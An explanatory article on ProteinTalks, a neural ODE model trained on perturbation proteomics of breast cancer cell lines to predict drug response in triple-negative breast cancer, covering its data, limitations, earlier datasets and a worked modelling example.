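# ProteinTalks: an AI model that predicts how breast cancer cells respond to drugs

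## What is ProteinTalks, and what problem is it meant to solve?

ProteinTalks is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that predicts whether a drug will work against a breast cancer cell. It bases this prediction on the amount of each protein in the cell and on patterns in how those amounts change after treatment. A team led from Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, built the model and described it in a paper published in *Nature* on 9 September 2026. The model is mainly meant for triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC), an aggressive form of the disease. Doctors have a growing number of drugs for TNBC but few tests to help them choose between them.

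### Choosing a drug for triple-negative breast cancer

Drug treatment for breast cancer depends heavily on which receptors, or signal-detecting proteins, the tumour cells carry. Three receptors guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, a growth receptor that some tumours overproduce. Hormone therapy works on tumours with the hormone receptors, and a separate family of drugs attacks tumours with too much HER2. Neither helps against triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC), because its cells lack both hormone receptors and do not overproduce HER2. *Metastatic Triple Negative Breast Cancer*, a review from the Royal Marsden Hospital in London, recounts how this left patients with chemotherapy for most of the past three decades (Browne, Esteban Garcia and Okines, 2026).

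Estimates of how common TNBC is range from about 10 to 20% of breast cancers. Abel (2026), in *Un modelo de IA predice qué medicamentos para el cáncer de mama*, a news report on ProteinTalks, gives 15 to 20%. Browne and colleagues give 10 to 15%, or roughly 300,000 cases a year worldwide. For Canada, Simmons, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for Canadian Breast Cancer Practice*, give about 10% overall and 20% among women under 40. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between populations, since TNBC is more frequent in younger women and about twice as frequent in Black women as in White women. Some may also come from differing definitions. The Canadian group recommends treating a tumour as triple-negative even if up to 10% of its cells carry the oestrogen receptor, whereas most immunotherapy trials mainly enrolled patients with the receptor on fewer than 1% of tumour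 cells.

Browne and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 12% of patients live five years once TNBC has spread to other organs. Only about half of these patients ever receive a second line of treatment, so there is often no chance to correct a poor first choice. This is a large part of why predicting drug response well would be useful.

Triple-negative breast cancers are named for what they lack, and they can differ in almost everything else. Studies of gene activity sort them into four subtypes. Basal-like 1 tumours divide fast and respond best to platinum chemotherapy before surgery, while basal-like 2 tumours rely on growth signals and are more resistant to conventional chemotherapy. Another subtype carries the receptor for androgens (male sex hormones), but trials of anti-androgen drugs found only modest benefit. Mariano, Marotti and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative proteomics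 analysis of triple-negative breast cancers*, attribute the poor outcomes to the variety among tumours and to the shortage of cancer-driving genes that drugs can target.

Treatment has still improved quickly. For many early-stage tumours, doctors now give chemotherapy before surgery together with pembrolizumab, an antibody that blocks a signal that restrains the patient's immune cells. In advanced disease, pembrolizumab is an option only if the tumour carries enough of a protein called PD-L1, which triggers that signal. About 70% of patients do not qualify for immunotherapy, according to HealthDay's *New Treatment Improves Survival for Aggressive Breast Cancer* (2026).

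In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two more drugs as first treatments for advanced TNBC. Both are antibody-drug conjugates, in which an antibody carries a cell-killing chemical to a protein on the tumour's surface, in this case TROP2. The FDA approved datopotamab deruxtecan on 22 May for patients who cannot have immunotherapy. In its trial of 644 patients, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 10.8 months, compared with 5.6 months on chemotherapy, and median survival was 23.7 months, compared with 18.7 (FDA, 2026). The FDA approved sacituzumab govitecan on 24 June. Given alone, it delayed progression from 6.9 months to 9.7. Given with pembrolizumab, it delayed progression to 11.2 months, compared with 7.8 months on pembrolizumab and chemotherapy (FDA, 2026).

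Doctors have only a few, fairly coarse tests for matching patients to these drugs. They check for PD-L1 and for inherited mutations in the DNA repair genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, because tumours with those mutations are sensitive to platinum drugs and to another class called PARP inhibitors. TROP2 does not help to select patients, since more than 85% of TNBC tumours have high levels of it. The choice between chemotherapies depends largely on what the patient has already had and which side effects she can tolerate. In both sacituzumab trials, the comparison group received whichever of three chemotherapy regimens the doctor preferred. Simmons and colleagues observe that the number and pace of new options have made decisions harder. Doctors lack a forecast of how a particular tumour will respond to each available drug, which the ProteinTalks team hopes eventually to provide.

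### Cell lines, proteomes and perturbations

Researchers can't give one patient sixty drugs in turn to see which works, but they can do something close to that with a cell line. A cell line is a population of cancer cells from one tumour that keep dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can split them among many dishes, treat each dish differently and repeat the whole experiment later. However, the dishes have no blood supply, no immune cells and none of the supporting tissue that physically blocks drugs from entering some real tumours. Pembrolizumab, for example, acts through immune cells, so testing it on cancer cells alone can't show whether it would work.

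The proteome is the set of proteins in a sample, with the amount of each. Researchers usually measure it with a mass spectrometer, which separates protein fragments by mass so they can work out which proteins were present and how much of each. Each measurement describes the cell at a single moment.

A perturbation is any deliberate intervention, such as adding a drug or switching off a gene, and perturbation proteomics measures how the proteome changes afterwards. These changes can reveal differences that were not visible before the intervention. For example, a drug might block a growth signal in two tumours that looked alike before treatment, but only one might respond by making more of another protein that restores the signal. Detecting that response takes more than one measurement. The ProteinTalks team measured proteins before treatment and at three times after it, for a total of more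 than 38 million measurements. Hani Goodarzi, a systems biologist at the Arc Institute in California, told Abel that repeated measurement was crucial because without it a dataset amounts to a pile of still images.

### Why measure proteins instead of RNA?

Most earlier models of this sort used RNA measurements. A cell copies an active gene into RNA and uses the RNA as instructions for making a protein, so the amount of RNA indicates how active the gene is. RNA is comparatively easy to measure, even in single cells, and public collections of RNA data are very large.

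The Hangzhou newspaper interview *西湖大学绘制出目前世界最精最全人体蛋白质“地图”* (郑, 2026) quotes Tiannan Guo, the Westlake scientist who leads the ProteinTalks work. Guo compares the genome to a blueprint and RNA to a list of plans, and points out that proteins carry out the work and are the final targets of almost all drugs. If a drug acts on proteins, its first effects should appear in them.

RNA is also an imperfect guide to how much protein a cell contains. Cells turn some RNA into protein faster than other RNA, and they break down some proteins within minutes while keeping others for days. A drug can alter either process without changing the RNA much. For example, fulvestrant, a hormone therapy for other kinds of breast cancer, causes cells to destroy their oestrogen receptors. Measuring only the receptor's RNA could miss this main effect.

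There is some direct evidence that this matters for prediction. Before ProteinTalks, Guo's group measured 6,091 proteins in 76 breast cancer cell lines and combined the results with existing genetic and RNA data. *Proteomic dynamics of breast cancer cell lines identifies potential therapeutic protein targets* (Sun, Ge and colleagues) reports that adding the proteins improved predictions of which drugs the cells were sensitive to. Ruedi Aebersold, a proteomics researcher at ETH Zurich, described similar evidence from yeast in a talk summarised in *The 2025 Westlake Autumn Symposium for AI Proteomics and Virtual Cell* (Sun, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026). In those results, the molecular differences that go with a visible trait appeared increasingly at the protein end of the chain from DNA to RNA to protein.

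Measuring protein amounts can also miss a drug's early effects. Cells switch many proteins on and off by attaching small chemical groups to them, which changes what a protein does without changing how much of it there is. Several cancer drugs work by blocking this switching. Their effects show up in protein amounts only later, once the cell has begun to make more of some proteins and less of others. This is another reason to keep measuring for hours or days after treatment.

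### From preprint to *Nature*

Guo trained in clinical medicine in China and earned a doctorate in cancer proteomics in Singapore. He then worked in Aebersold's laboratory in Zurich and led a cancer proteomics programme in Sydney, according to ASN Events' conference biography, *Tiannan Guo*. Aebersold also co-authored the study of 76 cell lines. The study's first author, Rui Sun, was later first author of both ProteinTalks papers.

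The team released the model in February 2025 in a preprint, a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it. In *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction*, Sun, Qian and colleagues called ProteinTalks a "foundation model", which researchers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to several tasks. The preprint already included the 38 million measurements and the claims about single drugs, drug combinations and resistance. Its evidence closer to patients came from human tumours growing in mice and from clinical records. In October 2025 Guo presented the model at a symposium at Westlake as "ProteinTalks (v1.0)", a tool for predicting drug response.

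*Nature* published the work under a new title, which La Nueva España's *Una "célula virtual" manejada con IA diseña tratamientos personalizados contra el cáncer* (2026) gives as *An operational perturbation proteomics-based virtual cell model*. News reports of the published version describe tests on patients' biopsies and on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from a patient's tissue. Scientists at Westlake University, Harbin Medical University and Peking University did most of the work, with help from other Chinese research centres and companies, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ создал "виртуальную клетку" для подбора лекарств против агрессивного рака груди* (2026).

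### A virtual cell with a narrow aim

Bunne, Roohani and colleagues define a virtual cell, in *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence*, as a computational model that simulates the biological functions and interactions of a cell. The first model of a whole cell, in 2012, represented a very simple bacterium using rules and equations that its makers wrote by hand. Bunne and colleagues want AI to learn the behaviour from data instead, and to cover molecules, cells and tissues in many states. Eric Xing, co-founder of the company GenBio AI, has a similar goal, which he described as "a simulator of biology" in Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026).

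ProteinTalks is a virtual cell in a much more modest sense, a computer model that predicts how a cell's state, represented as a list of protein amounts, changes in response to cancer drugs. Guo told Abel that the model is designed specifically for drug discovery for TNBC and does not fully simulate how a cell behaves. He also called it the first virtual cell model to be tested in a clinical setting. The authors stress that it remains a research tool and that doctors should not use it to prescribe treatment.

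*Towards the construction of a virtual yeast* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with Guo as senior author, gives an idea of how much a complete simulation would have to cover. It divides a yeast cell into eight working parts, including its membranes, its energy supply and its machinery for breaking down waste. Each part would have its own AI tool, and a language model would coordinate them. The proposal counts models trained on perturbation proteomics among the early forms of virtual cell. It also says that current models generally lack data from more than a few environments, more than one kind of measurement, and detail about where in the cell things happen.

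### What the team claims

According to La Nueva España and Abel, the *Nature* paper's main claims are that ProteinTalks can:

- predict how cancer cells respond to 81 drugs that were absent from its training data, with 88% accuracy;
- do better than several existing methods, including ones that rely on gene activity;
- find pairs of drugs that work better together than separately, four of them for TNBC;
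- identify proteins that help cells to resist treatment, such as AKR1C3 in the case of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel;
- sort patients by their likely response to treatment, risk of relapse and survival, using biopsies from 501 people with TNBC;
- pick out promising drugs for individual patients from a list of about 3,000, which the team then tested on cells from those patients' tumours.

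## What was measured to train the model?

The ProteinTalks team treated 18 breast cancer cell lines, 16 of them triple-negative, with 63 FDA-approved cancer drugs and 59 two-drug combinations. According to Abel, they measured 5,585 "protein groups" (explained below) before treatment and again after 6, 24 and 48 hours. They also recorded how well the cells survived, because a model can't learn to predict which drugs work without examples of drugs working and failing.

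Neither Abel nor La Nueva España gives the drug doses, which matter a lot in this kind of experiment. Eckert, Berner and colleagues tested 144 drugs at five concentrations each in *Decrypting the molecular basis of cellular drug phenotypes by dose-resolved expression proteomics* (2024). Some drugs altered proteins at very low doses and others only at high ones, so a team that uses a single dose has to choose it well.

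In their 2023 study of breast cancer lines, Sun and colleagues first found the dose of each drug that halved each line's growth. They exposed 5,000 cells in each small well to the drug for 72 hours, then added a chemical that living cells turn purple, so a paler well had fewer survivors. They used these growth-halving doses for the protein measurements, so a weak protein response was less likely to be due only to a dose too low for that line.

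### From cells to protein amounts

The news reports on ProteinTalks don't cover the laboratory steps. However, Sun and colleagues described their methods in detail in 2023, and the new experiment probably followed a similar course:

1. The researchers wash and freeze the treated cells, then break them open to release the proteins.
2. An enzyme cuts the proteins into short pieces called peptides, which are much easier to measure than whole proteins.
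3. The peptides pass through a narrow column that holds some back longer than others. They therefore reach the mass spectrometer spread out over about an hour instead of all at once.
4. The instrument gives the peptides an electric charge and sorts them by the ratio of mass to charge. It then breaks them into fragments and measures those too. Some methods fragment only the strongest signals, but this one works through the whole range in 66 slices and fragments everything in each.
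5. Software compares the fragment patterns with a library of about 195,000 known peptide signals. It then combines the signals from each protein's peptides into one estimate of how much of that protein the sample contained.

These estimates are relative, so they are good for detecting that the amount of a protein has doubled since the drug was added, but much less good for determining how many copies of it a cell contains.

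The last step also produces protein groups. The instrument detects peptides, and some peptides occur in more than one protein. For example, Eckert and colleagues describe an enzyme, CLK1, that has a full-length form and two shorter ones, all with the same front end. A peptide from the front end could have come from any of the three. If the software finds no other peptide that distinguishes the candidates, it reports them as one group with one amount. La Nueva España calls the 5,585 items "proteins", which is close enough for most purposes, but some may be sets of near-identical proteins that the instrument couldn't distinguish.

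The 5,585 groups are a large sample of the proteome but far from all of it. *Illuminating phenotypic drug responses of sarcoma cells to kinase inhibitors by phosphoproteomics*, a study of bone and soft tissue cancers, reports between 9,200 and 10,200 groups in each untreated line. In *Pan-cancer proteomic map of 949 human cell lines*, Gonçalves, Poulos and colleagues (2022) found that undetected proteins tended to come from less active genes, which suggests that the method favours abundant proteins.

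Many drug targets are scarce in cells. Eckert and colleagues detected 8,892 proteins but still missed the known targets of about a third of their drugs. In their simulations, that share rose quickly as the number of detected proteins fell.

### Missing values and batch effects

The instrument can detect a protein in one sample and miss it in the next. The amount may be too low to detect, or other peptides may have masked its signal. A blank in the data therefore doesn't mean the protein was absent.

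Sun and colleagues identified 8,952 proteins across their 76 breast cancer lines, but 54.6% of the entries in the table were blank. They dropped every protein that was missing from more than 90% of samples, which left 6,091 proteins and 34.7% blanks. For their drug predictions, they filled the remaining gaps with estimates based on similar measurements. This is standard practice, but if a drug almost eliminates a protein, the result may be a blank, and the estimate could then hide one of the drug's largest effects.

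Batch effects are differences between samples that come from how researchers handled them, for example on different days, with different supplies or on different machines. They are hard to avoid because large experiments take so long. Gonçalves and colleagues needed more than 10,000 hours of instrument time for 6,864 runs, which would take a single machine over a year. They ran samples of the same reference cells throughout to spot any drift. Sun and colleagues measured one of the four samples from each cell line on a different mass spectrometer and saw a mild shift in signal strength, which they largely corrected with software.

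Small shifts matter because a drug's effects are often small too. In the 2023 data, repeat measurements of the same line had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement), but even samples from different lines had a correlation of 0.74. Most of the proteome looks much the same in any breast cancer cell. If a team processed all the samples for one drug in the same week, a model could easily learn shifts in that week's measurements as if they were the drug's effects.

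### How much independent evidence is there?

The dataset contains roughly 6,800 separate proteomes, based on dividing 38 million measurements by 5,585 protein groups. This and the other calculations in this section are rough estimates from the reported totals, not figures from the *Nature* paper.

The number fits a fairly complete design. A full grid of 18 cell lines, 122 treatments and three time points after treatment would contain 6,588 proteomes, leaving a couple of hundred for untreated samples. In that case, the team would have measured most conditions only once. Alternatively, the 38 million may exclude blanks. If about a third of the entries were blank, as in the 2023 study, the same total would require just over 10,000 proteomes, enough to include repeat measurements.

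The proteomes come from only 18 cell lines. Samples from the same line share the same mutations and a similar starting proteome, so the 300th sample from one line adds far less information than the first sample from a new one. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues treated nine breast cancer lines with three drugs, the type of breast cancer affected the proteome more than the drugs did.

The many samples per line help to separate real changes from noise and show how proteins rise and fall together under different drugs, but they are much less useful for predicting how a tumour unlike any of the 18 lines would respond. Suppose a researcher wants to find proteins in untreated cells that predict sensitivity to a drug. With 18 lines, there are only 18 data points for each drug, and 5,585 candidate proteins. Even if none of the proteins were related to sensitivity, about five would show a correlation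 of 0.71 or stronger by chance. With 949 lines, practically none would. ProteinTalks is more complex than this protein-by-protein screen, but it has the same 18 lines to learn from.

If the 16 triple-negative lines were split evenly among the four subtypes of TNBC, each subtype would have only four. *Virtual cells*, a 2026 review of the field, makes the general point that more measurements improve statistical stability but can't replace diversity in the cells, drugs, doses and times that researchers test.

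Many of the proteins also carry overlapping information, so the 38 million measurements amount to far fewer than 38 million separate facts. Gonçalves and colleagues tried predicting drug response from a random 1,500 of their 8,498 proteins. The average correlation between predicted and actual response fell only from 0.49 to 0.43, so the smaller set kept 88% of the predictive power. They attribute this to proteins working in complexes and pathways whose members rise and fall together. The thousands of proteins that ProteinTalks doesn't cover are therefore less of a concern, since the ones it does cover probably carry much of the same information.

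### What changed after treatment

Before training a model, the team found that more than 800 proteins changed in amount after treatment. They called a fast-changing subset of these proteins "sentinels".

Eight hundred is about one protein group in seven, but such counts depend heavily on how large and consistent a change must be to be counted. Sun and colleagues counted more than 2,000 changed proteins for each of their three drugs in each line. Eckert and colleagues, working with leukaemia cells, found no change within 18 hours in 87% of all drug-protein pairs. Some drugs altered more than 1,000 proteins and others only a handful.

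Sentinels might reveal a cell's response well before it dies or recovers, but a protein can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with the drug's main effect. For example, the amount of a short-lived protein will shift soon after almost any disturbance. Proteins can also respond to many unrelated drugs. Eckert and colleagues found that 65 of their drugs altered the amount of the enzyme thymidylate synthetase, but only two of those are known to act on it directly. A change in a sentinel is therefore better evidence that something has happened to the cell than of what the drug did.

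The team has put the measurements in an open database, so other groups can check these patterns or train their own models. The code is also public. *Virtual cells* reports that a check on 11 September 2026 found no explicit licence for the trained model, so it is unclear what others may do with it.

### How the dataset compares with earlier ones

Hani Goodarzi of the Arc Institute told Abel that the protein data was unique in scale and gave virtual cell researchers kinds of data they had not had before. Earlier datasets cover more cell lines, and some cover more drugs or proteins, so whether he is right depends on what one counts.

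The earlier study closest in purpose is Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Large-Scale Characterization of Drug Responses of Clinically Relevant Proteins* (2020), which measured protein responses to 168 compounds in 319 cancer cell lines. MD Anderson's *Large-scale cancer proteomics study profiles protein changes in response to drug treatments* (2020) called it the largest dataset of its type at the time. Zhao and colleagues used antibodies, each of which sticks to one chosen protein, so they covered only about 210 protein markers. Their dataset has roughly 3.3 million values, about a twelfth of the ProteinTalks total. They also didn't test every drug on every line, and more than 1,500 of the treated samples came from one breast cancer line, MCF7.

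Still, the 2020 study gives some support to the idea behind ProteinTalks, because adding the proteins' responses to treatment made predictions of drug sensitivity more accurate. The technology has also advanced quickly since then. Zhao and colleagues wrote that measuring more than 10,000 samples was not feasible with other protein methods, and the ProteinTalks team has now measured nearly that many using mass spectrometry.

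Gonçalves and colleagues made about as many runs (6,864) as the ProteinTalks team, but spread them over 949 cell lines from 28 tissues and measured only untreated cells. They compared the results with survival tests of 625 drugs. In their data, untreated proteomes predicted drug response about as well as RNA did, which suggests that the main advantage of ProteinTalks, if it has one, would have to come from measuring cells after treatment.

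The 2023 study by Sun and colleagues looks like a small trial run for ProteinTalks. It combined a survey of 76 untreated breast cancer cell lines, 39 of them triple-negative, with a treatment experiment on nine lines. The treatment experiment used five time points after treatment, compared with three in ProteinTalks, but only three drugs.

| Dataset | Cell lines | Treatments | Proteins | Samples |
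|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinTalks | 18 | 63 drugs and 59 pairs | 5,585 groups | about 6,800 (estimate) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 319 | 168 compounds | about 210 | 15,492 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 949 | none | 8,498 | 6,864 |
| Sun and colleagues, untreated | 76 | none | 6,091 | 302 |
| Sun and colleagues, treated | 9 | 3 drugs | 5,621 | 432 |
| Eckert and colleagues | 1 | 144 drugs at five doses | 8,892 | about 770 (estimate) |

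The ProteinTalks training data covers thousands of proteins, dozens of drugs, several cell lines and several time points, a rare combination. *Design of combination therapeutics from protein response to drugs*, a 2025 paper on ovarian cancer, notes that large-scale studies that measure proteins without selecting them in advance are still lacking for that disease.

### What cells in a dish leave out

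Cells grown in a dish lack the immune and supporting cells found in a tumour. Technology Networks' *Comprehensive Single-Cell Atlas of Human Breast Cancer Created* reports that an atlas combining data from 138 patients describes many types of these cells. They affect cancer cells through chemical signals, direct contact and competition for nutrients, so a protein change that depends on a signal from an immune cell would never appear in the training data.

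A dish also can't reproduce what the rest of the body does to a drug. In a patient, the drug's concentration rises and falls as the body absorbs the drug and breaks it down. Some drugs don't work until the body has altered them. The liver has to convert cyclophosphamide, a common breast cancer chemotherapy, into its active form, so adding the unconverted drug to a dish would make it look far weaker than it is. A drug can also look very effective in a dish at a concentration that no patient could tolerate.

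Cell lines also change over the years as laboratories grow them. *Beyond abundance*, an article on the widely used HeLa line, describes versions that have become genetically different and now behave differently. Sun and colleagues suspected similar changes when their protein measurements matched older RNA data from the same breast cancer lines less well than they expected. Results from one laboratory's version of a line may therefore not fully apply to another's.

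Each measurement is an average over many cells. If one cell in a thousand can survive a drug, its proteins will barely affect the measurement at 6 hours, even though its descendants could later cause a relapse. By 48 hours, an effective drug may have killed many of the cells, so the measurement mainly reflects the survivors.

### What protein amounts leave out

Besides switching a protein chemically, a cell can move it to a different place or bind it to a partner without making more or less of it. *Beyond abundance* calls such activities "largely invisible to abundance profiling alone". Zhao and colleagues could detect some of the switching because some of their antibodies recognise only the chemically modified form of a protein, so their 210 markers include information missing from the 5,585 protein amounts.

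According to Eckert and colleagues, potent drugs usually reach their targets within minutes, and the first chemical switching follows within minutes to a few hours. The ProteinTalks team didn't measure chemical modifications, and its first sample after treatment, at 6 hours, would have come after most of these early events anyway.

As a result, protein amounts are a poor guide to what a drug acts on. Only about a quarter of the drugs that Eckert and colleagues tested changed the amount of their own target. Vorinostat, for instance, blocks the enzyme HDAC1. It changed the amounts of many other proteins, but not that of HDAC1 itself.

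Protein amounts are a better guide to what a drug does to the cell than to the drug's target. When Eckert and colleagues grouped their drugs by the kinds of protein that rose or fell, drugs that stop cells from dividing ended up together, and the groups also reflected the stage at which division stopped. The effect on the cell matters more than the target for ProteinTalks, since its main task is to predict whether the cell survives.

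## How does the model turn protein measurements into a prediction?

ProteinTalks is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, such as how fast the amount of a protein is falling at a given moment. In a neural ODE, a neural network calculates that rate from the cell's current state, and a computer adds up the changes to predict the cell's state hours or days later.

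According to the preprint's abstract, Sun and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They pretrained it on how protein amounts change over time, then applied it to specific tasks, including predicting drug efficacy (how well a drug works) and synergy. Two drugs are synergistic when their combined effect is larger than a stated rule predicts from the effect of each alone.

The abstract and the news reports on the *Nature* paper omit most of the design, including the size of the neural network, the format of its drug input, and its handling of missing protein values. They also don't specify whether the team trained the model on proteins and cell survival together or on proteins first. The team's public code should contain most of these details. The steps below are the general form of a neural ODE for this kind of data, and the published architecture may differ.

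### From a starting proteome to a forecast

1. A neural network called an encoder compresses the protein amounts in the untreated cells into a shorter list of numbers, z(0), which represents the state of the cells at time zero. Compression loses fairly little because so many proteins rise and fall together.
2. Another network, f, takes the current state and a description of the drug, and gives the rate at which each number in the list is changing: dz/dt = f(z, drug).
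3. The computer moves the state a small step forward at that rate, recalculates the rate from the new state, and repeats. This is called integration, and it continues through 6, 24 and 48 hours.
4. A decoder network converts the state at each of those times back into protein amounts.
5. During training, the computer compares these forecasts with the measured amounts. It then adjusts the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside all three networks, to make the errors smaller. It does this many thousands of times.

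Some neural ODEs skip the encoder and decoder and work on the measured quantities directly.

According to *Decoding cell fate*, a 2025 review, deep-learning models of drug-treated cells typically learn a compact description of the untreated cell, which the drug or other intervention then transforms. The models often make this change in a single step. For example, the compositional perturbation autoencoder, a model of RNA data covered in the 2026 review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, starts with the untreated state, adds a set of numbers each for the drug, the dose and the cell type, then decodes the total.

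A neural ODE has to fit a path over time instead of a single jump, using the same rule f for all the later measurements. The gaps between measurements can therefore be uneven, as they are here, and the model can make a forecast for 12 hours, when nobody measured the cells. However, that forecast is only as accurate as the rule. If a protein rose sharply at two hours and was back to normal by six, the ProteinTalks data would not show it.

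### A worked example

Suppose a drug lowers the amount of protein A. Set the starting amount to 1.0 and let it change according to

dA/dt = −0.05(A − 0.4) per hour.

The drug lowers A from 1 towards 0.4, more slowly as A gets closer. At the start the rate is −0.05 × 0.6 = −0.03 per hour, so after one hour A is about 0.97. The rate is then −0.0285 per hour, so after two hours A is about 0.94. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.84 at 6 hours, 0.58 at 24 and 0.45 at 48.

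In training, the computer would have the measured amounts and would need to find the rule. If it started with 0.02 instead of 0.05, it would predict 0.93, 0.77 and 0.63. All three are too high, so it would increase the 0.02 and try again.

Now add protein B, which rises after treatment and pushes A back up:

dA/dt = −0.05(A − 0.4) + 0.03(B − 1)

dB/dt = −0.05(B − 2)

B starts at 1.0 and climbs towards 2.0. This is a simple version of how a cancer cell can compensate for a drug.

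| Hours after treatment | A without B's influence | A with B's influence | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.70 |
| 48 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.91 |

At 6 hours, protein A is at nearly the same level whether or not B influences it, and measurement noise could easily hide the difference. By 48 hours, A has fallen by more than half in one case, while in the other it is only 13% below its starting level and rising. B's 26% rise at 6 hours is the early sign of this difference.

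With B's influence, A is also at 0.87 twice, once while falling and once while recovering. A rule that used only the level of A would have to give the same rate of change both times, so it could not produce this curve. This is the main technical reason to follow many proteins together, because the model needs enough information about the cell's present state to determine what happens next.

Each measurement averages over a dish of cells, so protein A can also appear to fall because the drug killed the cells that had the most of it. A neural ODE can fit that curve too, but the rule it learns will then describe the population, not a typical cell.

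### Pretraining and adaptation

There are far fewer survival results than protein measurements. If the team tested survival once for each treatment in each cell line, 18 lines and 122 treatments would give only 2,196 results, while the protein dataset has more than 38 million values. Pretraining uses the protein data. To forecast thousands of proteins, the network has to learn patterns such as which proteins recover after an initial fall, and some of these patterns probably help predict survival too.

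To adapt a pretrained model, researchers usually attach a small network that converts the forecast state of the cells into a single number, such as the share of cells likely to survive. They train this network on the survival results and either keep the pretrained weights fixed or let them change slightly. They can then attach a different small network for another task without repeating the compute-intensive pretraining. For a tumour biopsy, there may be no samples from after treatment, so a model of this kind would have to predict the later states from the starting proteome.

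Sun and colleagues report "consistently improved predictive accuracy" across several tasks, but they don't identify in the abstract what the model improved on. The most informative comparison would be with the same network trained on survival alone. If that network predicted survival equally well, the protein forecasts would be adding little, however accurate they were. The forecasts could also look accurate without being informative, because only about one protein group in seven changed after treatment, and predicting no change would be about right for most of the others.

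### Earlier equations for drug-treated cancer cells

Researchers were using differential equations to model drug-treated cancer cells before neural ODEs existed. Three studies of melanoma, a skin cancer, are especially close to ProteinTalks in purpose: Molinelli, Korkut and colleagues (2013), in *Perturbation Biology*; Korkut, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbation biology nominates upstream–downstream drug combinations in RAF inhibitor resistant melanoma cells*; and Nyman, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation biology links temporal protein changes to drug responses*. The computational biologist Chris Sander co-wrote all three, and they share essentially the same equation:

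dxᵢ/dt = εᵢ tanh(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + uᵢ) − αᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of protein i compared with untreated cells, on a scale where 1 means it has doubled and −1 means it has halved. Some of the x's stand for cell growth or death instead of proteins. The term uᵢ is the drug's direct effect on protein i. The interaction weight wᵢⱼ is the influence of protein j on protein i. More of j makes i rise if the weight is positive and fall if it is negative.

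The function tanh keeps the total between −1 and 1, which limits the rate, and εᵢ sets that limit. The last term pulls the protein back towards its starting level at a speed set by αᵢ. If no other protein influences protein i and the dose is constant, the equation takes the same form as the one-protein example above, with αᵢ in place of 0.05.

Finding the interaction weights is hard even for small networks. Molinelli and colleagues estimated that 20 items can form around 10^190 different networks if each influence is positive, negative or absent. They used a statistical shortcut that estimates how probable each value of each weight is, and they penalised every nonzero weight to favour networks with few interactions. They fitted the model only to the cells' end state, so their data did not constrain how the cells got there.

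Korkut and colleagues scaled this up to 99 items, with 82 protein measurements, five measures of cell behaviour such as survival, and 12 items representing the 12 drugs. They also gave the model a starting list of known protein influences from public databases, which it could override where the measurements contradicted it. Adding this list significantly improved the model's predictions.

Nyman and colleagues added change over time to the model by taking 124 protein measurements at eight points between 10 minutes and 67 hours, under 54 drug conditions. They fitted the model to single drugs and tested it on pairs. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.79 for cell growth and death alone, and 0.54 when they included the proteins. The combined correlation rose to 0.74 at the last time point, so the model predicted the cells' final state better than their early response.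 These are decent results for such a compact equation, but they come from one cell line, and every drug in the test pairs had already appeared alone in the training data.

### What readable weights offer, and what a neural network changes

A researcher can check an interaction weight against known biology. For instance, in the model from Nyman and colleagues, a drug that blocks the enzyme MEK reduced the activation of a protein called ERK, which is a well-established effect of the drug.

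Researchers can also use such a model to simulate interventions that nobody has tried. Molinelli and colleagues predicted that blocking the protein PLK1 would work against their melanoma cells, and an experiment confirmed it. Korkut and colleagues predicted that lowering the protein c-Myc while blocking BRAF or MEK would stop cells that had become resistant to drugs that block BRAF. A test with a compound that reduces c-Myc confirmed the prediction. Nyman and colleagues used their model to choose targeting the proteins IRS1 and EGFR together, and the two drugs combined slowed growth more than either alone.

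The weights are less certain than they look in a diagram, because a single fit might settle on one of many plausible networks. Nyman and colleagues therefore fitted 101 versions of their model to the same data and looked at which influences were strongest across the whole set.

The approach would also be very hard to extend to the ProteinTalks data. The 5,585 protein groups could influence one another in about 31 million ways, too many to estimate from overlapping measurements of 18 cell lines. A neural ODE with an encoder avoids this problem by learning rules for, say, a few hundred numbers instead of every pair of proteins. It still needs some protection against fitting noise, since a large network can have millions of weights.

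A neural network can also represent interactions between proteins that depend on conditions in the cell. In the melanoma equation, each interaction weight has a fixed sign, so if protein B raises protein A, it always does. In a real cell, B might raise A only when a third protein is present. The fixed sign matters less in a model of one cell line, but ProteinTalks has to cover 18, and the same change in a protein could have different effects in each.

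Nobody can read the model's rules directly, because each number in the compressed state mixes many proteins and each weight in the network means little alone. Molinelli and colleagues wrote in 2013 that neural networks had limited power to explain mechanisms and, in most cases, couldn't make good quantitative predictions for conditions outside their training data. Neural networks have improved enormously since then, but how well they predict such conditions is still unresolved. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, ask whether a model that obeys known biochemical rules predicts the effects of new drugs better than an otherwise identical model without them. They note that the ranking of models in recent tests changes with how researchers split the data and score the predictions.

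Researchers can recover some of the lost readability. They can raise one protein slightly in a neural ODE and see how the predicted rates of change for the others differ. The result resembles an interaction weight but holds only for that cell state and drug. *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network for RNA data and a method for tracing its predictions back to patterns of gene activity. Sun and colleagues credit the interpretability of ProteinTalks with revealing proteins linked to drug resistance, but the abstract doesn't describe their method.

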